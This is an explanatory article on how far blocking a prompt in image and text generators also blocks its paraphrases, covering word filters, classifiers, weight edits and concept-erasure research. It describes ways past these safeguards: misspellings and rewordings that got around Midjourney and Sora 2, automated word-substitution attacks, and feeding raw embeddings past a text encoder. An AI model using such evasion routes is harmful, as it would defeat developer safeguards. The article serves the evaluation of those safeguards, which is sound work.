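# How far blocking a prompt also blocks its paraphrases and close neighbours

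## What it means to redact a prompt, and what counts as a neighbour

Generative models produce text, images or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers often want to block certain prompts, such as those that produce nudity, a living person's face or a copyrighted cartoon character. A redaction is a change to the model, or to a classifier in front of it, meant to stop chosen inputs from producing the unwanted output. Its target may be a word, a concept, a fact or one particular prompt. But people can nearly always ask for the same thing in other words, and they also ask for harmless things in almost the same words. A redaction that works perfectly on its target may still fail on these neighbours, by missing the paraphrases or blocking the harmless requests.

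In 2023, the commercial image generator Midjourney used a list of banned words that blocked harmless prompts and missed rewordings of banned ones. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, wanted a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. Midjourney rejected the prompt, according to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023). It also banned "cervix", "fallopian tubes" and "speculum", but allowed "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope". When "gynecological exam" failed as well, Rockwell used the British spelling, "gynaecological", and received pictures that Midjourney's rules forbade, with nudity and with injuries unrelated to any medical treatment. The outlet's reporter found that "abortion" was banned, wrote "pregnancy termination" instead, and got a sexualised horror image of a teenage girl. Bill Howe,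 an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts gives "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". The article gives individual cases but no count of either error. Midjourney's owner, David Holz, said at the time that he was already testing a replacement that would not rely on banned words.

### Four ways to redact

A text-to-image model such as Midjourney turns a prompt into a picture in two stages. First, a text encoder converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar uses tend to get similar embeddings, so one can measure the distance between two texts like the distance between two points on a map, but in hundreds of dimensions. A second network then uses the embedding to guide how it makes the picture. In a diffusion model, the usual design, this network starts with noise that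 looks like television static and removes it step by step until an image remains. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a video generator that does the same with a whole clip.

A refusal is a response that declines the request. A language model may write the refusal itself because its training rewarded that answer, or software around the model may send a stock message instead of any output. Image generators with edited weights often don't refuse. When asked for something the developer removed, they draw something else, so a tester has to examine the picture to find out whether the redaction worked.

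The crudest redaction is the **word filter**, which compares text with a list and blocks any match, without changing the model. A filter can also check the model's output. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of a few other names, in any context. A report reproduced in the AI Incident Database traced this to a hard-coded output filter. One of the names was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had earlier invented falsehoods. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the error affected only the consumer apps. Developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface did not get the error, so the filter had removed nothing from the model.

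A **trained input classifier** replaces the list with a second model. Developers train it on prompts that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It then scores each new prompt, and the system blocks those that score too high. It can catch wordings that nobody listed in advance, though how many depends on its training examples. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes text and image classifiers that check prompts before the video is generated, and further checks on the finished video.

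These layers still let some paraphrases through and blocked some prompts they should have allowed. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that in the autumn of 2025 Sora 2 refused "Animal Crossing gameplay" but recreated the Nintendo game when a reporter called it "crossing aminal". It also refused the cartoon *American Dad* by name, then produced what looked like a clip of the show from a description of a big-chinned father in a blue suit and a grey alien. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that eight days after the launch, Sora 2 would not show Dracula hanging out in Paris or draw characters in the public domain. OpenAI has not explained which layers produced these results, so they are evidence about the whole system rather than about classifiers alone.

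A **weight edit** changes some of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Concept erasure, which edits an image generator so that it no longer depicts a named thing, person or style, usually works this way. So does most unlearning, which edits a model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or facts. The simplest method is to train the model a little more on one corrected example. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that this tends to overfit, so the model changes its answer to that one question but fails on rewordings of it and goes wrong on unrelated questions. Their method starts from the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make the desired answer more likely. A small auxiliary network then turns the gradient into a narrower update. They train that network so that the edited model answers a rewording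 correctly and its output on a random other input stays the same.

An **intervention on internal activations** changes the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing an input, but leaves its weights unchanged. If a pattern in these activations correlates with a concept, software can subtract or weaken that pattern each time the model runs. The prompt's wording then matters only through the pattern it produces. A rewording that reaches the same output through other activations gets past the intervention, and a harmless prompt that produces the same pattern is disrupted.

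### Edit scope, coverage and preservation

Research on correcting facts in language models gives the most exact account of what a redaction should cover. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. For example, the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" might correct a model's out-of-date answer. Rewordings of that question are in scope. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" are hard in-scope examples, because their answers are not "Boris Johnson" and the model has to work them out. A hard out-of-scope example closely resembles the edit, but the model's answer to it should not change. If an edit corrects the class of the ship USS *Lawrence*, the same question about USS *Sumner* is a hard out-of-scope example.

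For redactions, then, an in-scope neighbour is one that the redaction should change, and an out-of-scope neighbour is one that it should leave alone. Two fractions describe the result:

coverage = (in-scope neighbours on which the redaction works) ÷ (in-scope neighbours tested)

preservation = (out-of-scope neighbours on which the model still behaves as it should) ÷ (out-of-scope neighbours tested)

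Neither coverage nor preservation is enough on its own, because a model that refuses every prompt has a coverage of 1 and a preservation of 0, and an untouched model has roughly the reverse. In the question-answering tests of Mitchell and colleagues, coverage corresponds to "edit success", the share of in-scope inputs that get the right new answer. Preservation corresponds to one minus "drawdown", the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the answer changes, even for the better.

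Both fractions depend a lot on which neighbours the tester picks. The 2022 paper applied ten edits at a time to a question-answering model and tested them on simple rewordings, then on a set that also included the harder logical cases. With the harder cases included, edit success fell from 0.572 to 0.321 for ordinary further training, and from 0.944 to 0.515 for a method that stored each edited question and gave the new answer to any input close enough to it.

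The paper's proposed method, SERAC, held up better, at 0.986 and 0.913. It keeps the edits in a separate memory, uses a classifier to decide whether a new input falls within the scope of any of them, and sends the input to a second model if it does. Because the two steps are separate, the authors could see that recognising which questions an edit applied to was harder than producing the new answer. On hard in-scope questions, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 0.985 to 0.855, while the second model's fell only from 0.996 to 0.987.

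### The kinds of neighbour

Suppose a developer wants an image generator to stop drawing bicycles and targets the prompt "a bicycle leaning against a wall". The neighbours of that prompt differ from it in quite distinct ways.

| Kind of neighbour | Example | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "a bycicle leaning against a wall" | in scope |
| Synonym | "a pushbike leaning against a wall" | in scope |
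| Paraphrase | "a wall with somebody's bike propped up on it" | in scope |
| Translation | "ein Fahrrad, das an einer Mauer lehnt" | in scope |
| Description without the name | "a two-wheeled vehicle with pedals and handlebars" | in scope |
| Combination with other content | "a bicycle and a red umbrella on a beach" | in scope |
| Category member | "a tandem" | usually in scope |
| Vector that corresponds to no words | an embedding, found by computer search, that makes the model draw a bicycle | in scope |
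| Same words, another meaning or purpose | "a footballer scoring with a bicycle kick" | out of scope |
| Same sentence form, another subject | "a ladder leaning against a wall" | out of scope |

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the text encoder and feed a vector of numbers straight into the network that makes the picture. The vector need not be the embedding of any sentence, and a word filter has no text to compare with its list.

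The right-hand column depends on what the developer wants to redact and why. A tandem counts as a bicycle and a tricycle might, but ordinary bicycles would be out of scope if the target were tandems. If Midjourney banned "placenta" to keep out pornography, the prompt for the cell biologist's picture was an out-of-scope neighbour, even though it contained the exact target word. If the company had wanted to block all reproductive anatomy, refusing that prompt would have been correct. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they have the person who trains the editor supply examples that are in scope and examples that are out of scope.

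### Why one radius is not enough

Distance from the target means something different for each kind of neighbour, so a single radius can't describe where a redaction stops taking effect. If it could, a developer would only have to set the radius wide enough to include the synonyms and narrow enough to exclude the harmless prompts.

Spelling shows this most plainly. The distance between two words can be measured as the fewest single letters one has to add, drop or replace to turn one into the other. "Bycicle" and "icicle" are both two changes from "bicycle", so no cutoff includes the misspelling and excludes "icicle". "Fahrrad", German for "bicycle", shares no letters with it and is seven changes away. A cutoff high enough to include "Fahrrad" would also include every word of seven letters or fewer.

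Distance between embeddings does better with synonyms and, if the encoder is multilingual, with translations, but it can miss small differences that matter. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical sentences, one reporting 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States and the other 111,000. An edit may make one true and leave the other false, and the authors suspect that a single embedding per sentence seldom captures the difference reliably. On their fact-checking task, a scope classifier that measured the distance between two embeddings had a drawdown of 0.247, which means that about a quarter of the out-of-scope claims got a changed answer. A classifier of the same type that took the edit and the new claim together as input reduced this to 0.074 and raised edit success from 0.792 to 0.831. Changing the radius could not have improved both, because a wider radius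 can only add inputs and a narrower one can only drop them.

Combining a bicycle with umbrellas and beaches in a prompt may also move the prompt's embedding away from that of the bare word "bicycle", though the bicycle is still in the picture. "A ladder leaning against a wall" may stay close to the original sentence because it keeps most of the wording. Even a language-model editor with an explicit distance threshold measures that distance in one particular set of internal numbers. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the kind of neighbour or the measure of distance is specified.

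### The remaining rate

Coverage counts each neighbour as either blocked or not blocked. But an image generator gives a different picture each time it runs the same prompt, and some neighbours rarely produced the unwanted output even before the edit. The remaining rate, which allows for both, is the frequency of the unwanted output after the edit divided by its frequency before the edit, on the same inputs.

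Suppose the bicycle model makes 100 pictures from prompts with "pushbike" and 100 from prompts with "bycicle". Before the edit, 100 pictures in the first set and 40 in the second show a bicycle, because the model often fails to interpret the misspelling correctly. After the edit, 20 pictures in each set show a bicycle.

remaining rate for the synonym = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20

remaining rate for the misspelling = 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50

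The edit removed four fifths of the bicycles that the synonym used to produce, but only half of those that came from the misspelling. A tester who looked only at the edited model would miss this difference, because both wordings now produce a bicycle 20 per cent of the time. The frequency after the edit should still be reported alongside the ratio, because the two wordings now work equally often for a user who wants a bicycle.

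The remaining rate is unreliable when the unwanted output was rare before the edit. A drop from two pictures in 100 to one gives a remaining rate of 0.50, based on a difference of a single image. If the unwanted output never appeared before the edit, the rate is undefined. It can also exceed 1 if the edit makes the unwanted output more common.

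## Redacting colour words from a bird-image generator

A developer can define a redaction by the images a model should never produce or by the prompts it should no longer follow. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, defined it by images. They worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs) that took no prompt. A GAN learns to make images by competing against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Kong and Chaudhuri specified a set of unwanted images and trained the GANs further, aiming for a zero probability of producing any of them.

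They also showed why deleting training data may not be enough. In a small example, they drew 80 numbers from a bell curve and fitted a new curve to them. Then they removed every number beyond 1.5 in either direction and fitted the curve again. The second fitted curve was narrower but still gave considerable probability to the numbers they had removed.

This approach becomes impractical once a model takes prompts, because there are unlimited prompts and each has its own range of possible outputs. In *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) therefore redacted prompts that are very likely to lead to unwanted content, rather than the outputs themselves. They accepted that a harmless prompt such as "a day in the park" might still, very rarely, produce a violent picture. In UC San Diego's *Fighting AI Fire with ML Firepower*, Chaudhuri calls this framing the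 main contribution of the work.

### The reference prompt

Each redacted prompt gets a reference prompt, an acceptable substitute whose pictures the model should produce instead. If c is the user's prompt and ĉ its reference prompt, the rule is:

pictures for c after the edit = pictures for ĉ before the edit, if c is redacted

pictures for c after the edit = pictures for c before the edit, if it is not

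Kong and Chaudhuri change only the conditioning network, the part of a generator that turns the prompt into numbers for the layers that make the picture. H is this network before the edit, and H′ is the network after it. If H′(c) equals H(ĉ) for every redacted prompt c and its reference prompt ĉ, the remaining layers receive the same input they used to receive for ĉ, so they produce the kind of picture they would have produced for ĉ. Because the change is in the weights, someone who downloads the model can't simply switch it off, as they could a filter.

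The rule covers only the prompts on the redacted list, so it misses any synonym that the developer forgot to add. Any blocking beyond the list has to come from the way a real network approximates the rule.

### The exact edit for class labels

For a very simple generator, one can satisfy the rule exactly. Suppose the model takes one of k labels instead of a sentence, and represents label i by a vector v_i of k numbers. No vector in the set is a combination of the others. The conditioning network multiplies the vector by a matrix M. The developer wants to redact label j and use label r as its reference, so the new matrix M′ must meet two conditions:

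M′v_i = Mv_i for every label i other than j

M′v_j = Mv_r

The first condition requires the difference M′ − M to map every protected vector to zero, so each row of the difference is orthogonal to all the protected vectors. With k − 1 protected vectors in a k-dimensional space, the rows can lie along only one direction, u. The difference therefore has the form ωuᵀ, where ω is a column vector still to be found.

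The second condition gives ω. Applied to v_j, the difference has to supply exactly the gap between the old output and the wanted one, so ω(u·v_j) = M(v_r − v_j). Dividing by u·v_j, which cannot be zero because v_j is independent of the protected vectors, gives the complete edit:

M′ = M + M(v_r − v_j)uᵀ ÷ (u·v_j)

In the simplest case, each label's vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. The edit then replaces the column of M for label j with a copy of the column for label r. Kong and Chaudhuri tried this on a GAN that draws handwritten digits, redacting 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 9, 8, 7 and 6 as the references. In the samples they show, the redacted labels produce the reference digits and the other six labels still work, but they give no error count.

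### How much of the edit reaches other inputs

Kong and Chaudhuri apply the formula only to the labels themselves. Its effect on other inputs is a further deduction that they don't make. Multiplying the difference between the two matrices by an arbitrary input v gives:

M′v − Mv = [(u·v) ÷ (u·v_j)] × M(v_r − v_j)

The last factor is the full change the target receives. Every other input receives the same change, scaled by (u·v) ÷ (u·v_j).

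A made-up example with two labels shows how this fraction relates to distance. Let the target be v_j = (1, 0) and the protected label be v_1 = (0.8, 0.6), which is also the reference. Then u = (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to v_1 because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and u·v_j = 0.6. For the input v = (0.98, 0.2), u·v = 0.588 − 0.16 = 0.428, which is about 71% of u·v_j.

| Input | Distance from the target | Share of the edit |
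|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | 0 | 100% |
| (0.98, 0.2) | 0.20 | 71% |
| (0.98, −0.2) | 0.20 | 125% |
| (0.8, 0.6), the protected label | 0.63 | 0% |
| (0, −1) | 1.41 | 133% |

The second and third inputs are equally close to the target, but one receives far more of the edit than the other. The last input is the farthest away and changes the most. So distance from the target doesn't determine how much of the edit an input receives. Inputs that receive equal shares of the edit lie on straight lines parallel to the protected vector, and these lines extend indefinitely.

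The share measures how far an input moves, not how well the redaction works on it. The input (0.98, 0.2) mixes 0.71 parts target with 0.33 parts protected label. The edit replaces all of the target's part with the reference, so none of the target remains even though the share is 71%. The larger danger here is to harmless inputs such as (0, −1), which a developer who looked only at distance would think safe.

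If the vectors have more dimensions than there are labels, the edit is no longer unique. If both labels in the example are given a third coordinate of zero, u could be either (0.6, −0.8, 0) or (0.6, −0.8, −3). Both choices redact the target perfectly and leave the protected label unchanged, so a developer who tested only the labels would see no difference. But the first choice applies the whole edit to the neighbour (1, 0, 0.2), while the second applies none of it.

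Inner products also determine how far the effects of related methods extend. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edit a layer of an image generator by adding a matrix to its weights. The rows of this matrix are all multiples of one vector, which they calculate from the target and the overall statistics of the layer's inputs. The edit changes the layer's output for each input in proportion to that input's inner product with the vector.

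In a full-sized model, an edit can affect even the inputs it was designed to protect. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, using an edit orthogonal to the embeddings of protected concepts. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of the other nine objects still fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They attribute this partly to the model adding position information to each word's embedding, so that the edited matrix receives a slightly different vector from the one they protected.

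### Training the edit into the bird generator

A sentence goes through several non-linear layers, and for these there is generally no exact formula. Kong and Chaudhuri instead use distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. They train H′ to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = average over other prompts of ‖H′(c) − H(c)‖ + λ × average over redacted prompts of ‖H′(c) − H(ĉ)‖

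The first part penalises any change to prompts that are not redacted. The second penalises any remaining distance between a redacted prompt and its reference. A higher weight λ favours the redaction over leaving other prompts unchanged.

Kong and Chaudhuri tested this on DM-GAN, a generator that Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2019) had trained on captioned photographs of birds. It first makes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, then refines it to 128 by 128 and then to 256 by 256. Each of the three stages has its own conditioning network. Kong and Chaudhuri retrained these networks in order, because the later stages also take the earlier image as input. Retraining took about half an hour on one graphics card, while training the original model takes more than a day.

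The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, with 150 species for training and 50 others for testing. For *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) paid workers in the United States to write ten one-sentence captions for each picture. The researchers asked for at least ten words about the bird's appearance and told the workers not to use figures of speech, name the species or describe the background.

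Kong and Chaudhuri chose which captions to redact by the words they contained. In one experiment they redacted every caption containing "blue" and made each one's reference caption by changing "blue" to "red". In another they redacted "blue wings" and "red wings", substituting "white wings". They also had to list "wings that are blue" and "wings that are red", since these phrases mean the same but don't contain the target phrases.

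If Kong and Chaudhuri had left the longer phrases out of the redaction, captions containing them would have counted as ordinary prompts, and the first part of the loss would have trained the model to keep drawing blue wings for them. The same applies to any caption that described a bird as "azure" in the experiment on "blue". They did not train a version without the longer phrases, so their results don't show how far redacting only the shorter ones would also have blocked the longer ones.

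Kong and Chaudhuri remark in a footnote that any word other than "blue" would do as the substitute. The method does allow any other word, but later work on Stable Diffusion found that the choice affects how far the erasure spreads. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the erasure method fixed and varied only the concept that replaced the target. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target more strongly than replacements that overlapped with it, but did the most damage to its neighbours. The best compromise was usually a closely related concept that lacked the target's defining features. By that standard, "red" is a sensible substitute for "blue", though Kong and Chaudhuri compared no alternatives.

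### Results on new captions

Kong and Chaudhuri judged the pictures with a pair of encoders that score how well an image fits a caption. Their most direct measure is the share of pictures that fit the reference caption better than the redacted one. With the basic version of the method, this share was between 71.7% and 89.7%. If the other pictures count as unwanted output, the remaining rates can be calculated from the same figures for the unedited model.

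| Redacted words | Substitute | Redacted training captions | Unwanted before the edit | Unwanted after the edit | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | "red" | 6,113 | 96.8% | 10.3% | 0.11 |
| "long beak", "white belly" | "short beak", "black belly" | 10,377 | 94.8% | 16.4% | 0.17 |
| "yellow", "red" | "black" | 29,514 | 94.0% | 23.0% | 0.24 |
| "blue wings", "red wings" | "white wings" | 732 | 95.9% | 28.3% | 0.30 |

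The edited model had not seen the test captions, which described species that were not in the training set, so the redaction carried over to new sentences containing the same words. This corresponds to combining the target with other content. The redaction did worst on wings, perhaps because it had only 732 examples and had to link a colour to one part of the bird. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because "yellow" and "red" had by far the most and still did second worst.

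A stricter measure is the share of pictures that fit the reference caption better than they fit any of 100 random captions. This share was 46.9% to 66.2% for the edited models, against 7.2% to 13.5% before the edit. Zhu and colleagues reported 72.3% for the unedited model on a nearly identical test with its ordinary captions, so even a perfect redaction might not have scored much higher than that.

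For "yellow" and "red", the most demanding case, Kong and Chaudhuri also enlarged the first conditioning network, left part of it untrained, and raised λ from 1 to 3 during training. Unwanted pictures fell from 23.0% to 15.8%, which lowers the remaining rate to 0.17.

Bau and colleagues designed the comparison method for generators without prompts. Kong and Chaudhuri adapted it to DM-GAN and found that 39.8% to 84.9% of its pictures still fitted the redacted caption at least as well as the reference. It is a weak baseline because it changes the layers that make the picture and doesn't distinguish well between prompts.

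Kong and Chaudhuri report no comparable figure for preservation. For prompts outside the redaction, they give only the Inception Score, which is higher when an image classifier can easily recognise each picture and the set is varied. For the "blue" redaction it barely changed, from 5.18 to 5.21. But the score doesn't take the caption into account, so a model could draw sharp, varied birds of the wrong colour and still score well. It is also a doubtful guide to quality here, since the comparison method produced blurry pictures yet scored higher than the unedited model. For the wings redaction, a caption describing a bird with a blue belly and brown wings would be a hard test, because it is out of scope but close to the redacted captions. The experiments don't separately test such captions.

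Kong and Chaudhuri also redacted voices from DiffWave, a speech generator trained on recordings of one woman. The reference for each clip was the same speech in her voice, which they made with voice-cloning software. They used four to six minutes of speech from each of five people, then tested the edited model on other recordings of the same people. A classifier still recognised the redacted voice in at most 16% of clips for the four women, but in 29% to 52% for the one man, depending on the version of the method. With only one male voice in the test, it isn't clear whether his sex affected the result.

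### Searching for word substitutions

The captions in these tests came from people who were simply describing birds. To see what a determined user might achieve, Kong and Chaudhuri ran an automated search that replaced words in a redacted caption and kept the replacements that brought the picture closer to the original caption. An attack succeeded if the final picture matched the original caption better than it matched the reference caption.

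| Redacted words | Unwanted pictures without a search | Attack success rate | Attack success rate for the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 10.3% | 35.5% | 81.1% |
| "long beak", "white belly" | 16.4% | 50.3% | 92.8% |
| "yellow", "red" | 23.0% | 59.9% | 95.5% |
| "blue wings", "red wings" | 28.3% | 65.7% | 97.4% |

The edit resisted the search much better than the comparison method did, but the search still defeated it in more than half of cases for three of the four redactions. Each success rate was already above zero before the search began, and the search raised it by between 25 and 37 percentage points. These figures are for the basic version of the edit, and Kong and Chaudhuri report no attack on the refined version.

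In all six successful examples that the paper prints, the prompt still contains the redacted colour word rather than a synonym. The search changed the words around it, mostly into nonsense, and that was enough to weaken the redaction. An ordinary word filter would have stopped all six prompts. The redaction evidently depended on "yellow" appearing among normal caption words.

The attack success rates are therefore weak evidence about paraphrases that a person would write. They may also overstate how often a viewer would see the redacted colour. The search looks for pictures that satisfy an automatic score, so it can succeed by exploiting the score's mistakes without restoring the colour. Kong and Chaudhuri don't report how often human viewers saw the colour.

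### Untested neighbours and the limits of the method

The experiments didn't measure natural paraphrases or misspellings separately, so there is no figure for "azure" or for a description that avoids colour words altogether. They didn't test translations either, though such a test would have meant little for a generator trained only on English bird captions. Reed and colleagues' instructions to their workers had also made the test captions unusually uniform. Since the workers left out species names, the tests can't show whether a model with "blue" redacted would still draw a blue bird when asked for a blue jay.

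Kong and Chaudhuri doubt that any such method can remove an output completely, although their earlier paper had set zero probability as the goal. In the 2023 paper, they prove a proposition about normalising flows, generators that turn random noise into data with a smooth, reversible function. Running the function backwards from any set of outputs with non-zero volume leads to a region of noise that also has non-zero volume. The noise follows a bell curve, which gives every such region a positive probability, so the model must produce those outputs with positive probability too.

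The proof covers flows that take no prompt. It does not apply directly to the bird generator, whose function can't be run backwards. Kong and Chaudhuri offer it as a reason to think complete redaction may be impossible for most deep generative models. The proof also sets no minimum for the probability, which could be far too small to matter in practice.

Kong and Chaudhuri see further training as a more practical obstacle. They believe, but don't prove, that no redaction can stop someone who has the model's weights and a collection of unwanted examples from training the model on those examples. They add that researchers haven't yet agreed on what robustness to hostile prompts should mean for such generators, and they recommend combining several safeguards.

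Their method also needs a conditioning network separate from the rest of the generator. They say it doesn't transfer easily to models that mix text and image information throughout, which include many of the larger image generators. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by retraining only the text encoder, again on pairs of unwanted and acceptable prompts. They have applied this method to two versions of Stable Diffusion.

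## Erasing a name from Stable Diffusion and testing its synonyms

Kong and Chaudhuri had to specify which captions to redact and give each one a substitute. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only a short description of what to erase, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". It needs no list of paraphrases, and the model generates its own training images. If erasing one description also erased others with the same meaning, developers wouldn't have to think of every synonym.

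### How ESD steers a model away from a concept

Stable Diffusion is an openly available diffusion model. At each step its network predicts the noise in a half-finished picture, either with the user's prompt or with an empty one. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. In normal use, the software exaggerates this difference by a factor α, which is greater than 1:

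prediction used = prediction for the empty prompt + α × (prediction for the prompt − prediction for the empty prompt)

ESD reverses the pull. If c is the description to erase, it trains the edited model towards:

new prediction for c = old prediction for the empty prompt − η × (old prediction for c − old prediction for the empty prompt)

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original model predicts 2.0 for the empty prompt and 2.5 for "Eiffel Tower". With η = 1, ESD trains the model to predict 1.5 for "Eiffel Tower". With α = 7.5, a common setting, the software used 2.0 + 7.5 × 0.5 = 5.75 before the edit. If the prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed, the software now uses 2.0 − 7.5 × 0.5 = −1.75, which pushes the picture away from the tower as strongly as the old value pushed it towards the tower.

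In each round of training, the edited model partly generates one picture from the prompt c. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with c and once with the empty prompt. The formula combines these two predictions into a target, and a small change to the weights moves the edited model's own prediction for c closer to it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds.

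They derived the formula from an aim that concerns pictures, not prompts. The more strongly the original model associates a picture x with c, the less likely x should become:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x ÷ (old probability of c given x)^η

Taken literally, this would cover every wording that leads to a picture of the tower, but the training uses only the prompt c. It affects other wordings only because the model processes them with the same weights.

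The reach of the edit therefore depends on which weights the developer retrains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, which help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains "car". Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for removing an artist's style when a prompt names the artist, and ESD-u for removing nudity whatever the wording. When they erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some features, while ESD-x left those styles almost unchanged.

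A higher η also does more damage to unrelated images. When the target was "nudity", ESD-u removed 83% of nudity with η at 1 and 92% with η at 10, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary kinds of object grew from 7% to 34%.

### Erasing a paraphrase and prompting the name

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether ESD responds to words or to meaning by erasing five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", apparently each from a separate copy of the model. The paraphrases included "Parisian Iron Lady", "Famous Tower in Paris" and "A famous landmark of Paris".

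They used ESD-x, the version with the narrower effect, and made 100 images from prompts that named the Eiffel Tower, such as one about a musician playing in front of it. The tower appeared in 79 of the original model's 100 images and in an average of 38 out of 100 for the edited models.

remaining rate = 38 ÷ 79 = 0.48

This test measures how far erasing a paraphrase also blocks the name, but developers usually erase the name and want its paraphrases to stop working too. Gandikota and colleagues say they also ran the reverse test "with similar results", but they give no figures for it.

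They conclude that ESD responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to specific words. The results partly support this. An edit tied to the exact words would have left the count near 79, and one that fully captured the meaning would have brought it close to zero. The average may also hide large differences between prompts, because "Famous Tower in Paris" points to the Eiffel Tower much more directly than "A famous landmark of Paris" does.

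An example in *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) suggests why even the vaguer phrase had an effect. When asked for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris", an unedited Stable Diffusion drew both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. So when ESD trains on "A famous landmark of Paris", many of its half-finished pictures probably contain the tower. Some probably also contain the Arc de Triomphe, which would make that harder to draw too. The Eiffel Tower test includes no count for other landmarks.

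### "Naked" and "Starry Night"

Erasure can also miss a neighbouring word entirely. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted ESD to Janus-Pro, an image generator built around a language model. Janus-Pro predicts a picture one small patch at a time, using the prompt and the earlier patches. After they erased "nudity", prompts containing "naked" still produced nude images.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to how the two models represent words. They argue that related words are so strongly correlated in Stable Diffusion that "nudity" can stand for a wide range of content, whereas a language model separates meanings more finely, so training on one word affects the others less. This is plausible, but the evidence is a set of sample pictures without counts. A poor adaptation could explain the failure just as well, since the adapted ESD trained on randomly chosen patches and visibly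 damaged the images.

Their own method trains on many prompts that contain the concept, each paired with a version that doesn't, and it processes longer runs of patches together. On 1,539 prompts that ask for nudity through metaphor and implication, it reduced the number that produced nudity from 888 to 382, or 43% of the original number. But its pictures for ordinary captions got worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of a set of pictures differ from those of a reference set. The FID nearly doubled, from 25.37 to 50.42.

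Fuchi and Takagi erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion with Semi-Permeable Membrane, a method that adds small modules to the model, and then asked for "A painting of starry night." The picture still looked like a Van Gogh. They explain that the painting's title and the style often occur together, so the title can bring back the style without the artist's name.

Gandikota and colleagues had run nearly the reverse test. They used ESD to erase a single painting, *The Starry Night*, with the painting itself as the training image, and Van Gogh's general style hardly changed. The two tests used different methods, but the erasure didn't spread between the painting and the style in either one.

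To test indirect prompts more widely, Fuchi and Takagi applied 11 erasure methods, including ESD, to 18 targets. For most targets, a language model wrote prompts that implied the target without naming it, and they kept the prompts that made the unedited model draw it. An erasure scored zero if the target still appeared. Otherwise, its score was the similarity between the edited model's picture and the unedited model's.

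For artistic styles, ESD had the lowest average of the 11 methods, at 0.178, and nine methods scored 0.333 or lower. The highest score, 0.578, came from a method that badly damaged unrelated pictures. The averages for celebrities were higher, from 0.477 to 0.749. An erasure that works also loses points for any other change to the picture, so these scores are not success rates. Still, they suggest that it is easier to bring back a style by describing it than to bring back a face.

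### How far the damage spreads

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how much erasing one concept damages others, both close and distant. They built a test set, NetFive, from 25 categories that a standard image classifier can recognise. It has five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), each with one main concept and four related ones.

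They chose the related concepts by how often the classifier confused them with the main one. For example, they made 500 pictures of an English springer, a breed of spaniel. The classifier listed "Clumber spaniel" among its ten best guesses for 315 of them, "English setter" for 160 and "Border collie" for 39. NetFive therefore measures closeness by visual similarity, not by spelling or text embeddings.

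Bui and colleagues then erased one concept at a time, training the model to treat its name like an empty prompt. They used the edited model to make 500 pictures of each concept in the set and counted how many the classifier recognised, accepting any of its five best guesses. After they erased "English springer", the classifier recognised none of the pictures made from that prompt. Recognition of the other dogs also fell sharply, while recognition of most vehicles, instruments and buildings hardly changed. The same pattern held for the other targets and for a later version of Stable Diffusion. Erasing "Taylor Swift" or "gun", which have no close relations in NetFive, had little effect on recognition of most of the 25 concepts.

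Bui and colleagues call this property locality. It would fit the idea of a radius around the target, but two other findings do not. First, erasing concept A could harm B more than erasing B harmed A, although the distance between them is the same in both directions. Second, pictures of "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe" got worse whatever the researchers erased. The original model already had trouble drawing both, with only about 60% to 80% of the pictures recognisable. So the harm to a neighbour depends both on how close it is to the target and on how well the original model could draw it.

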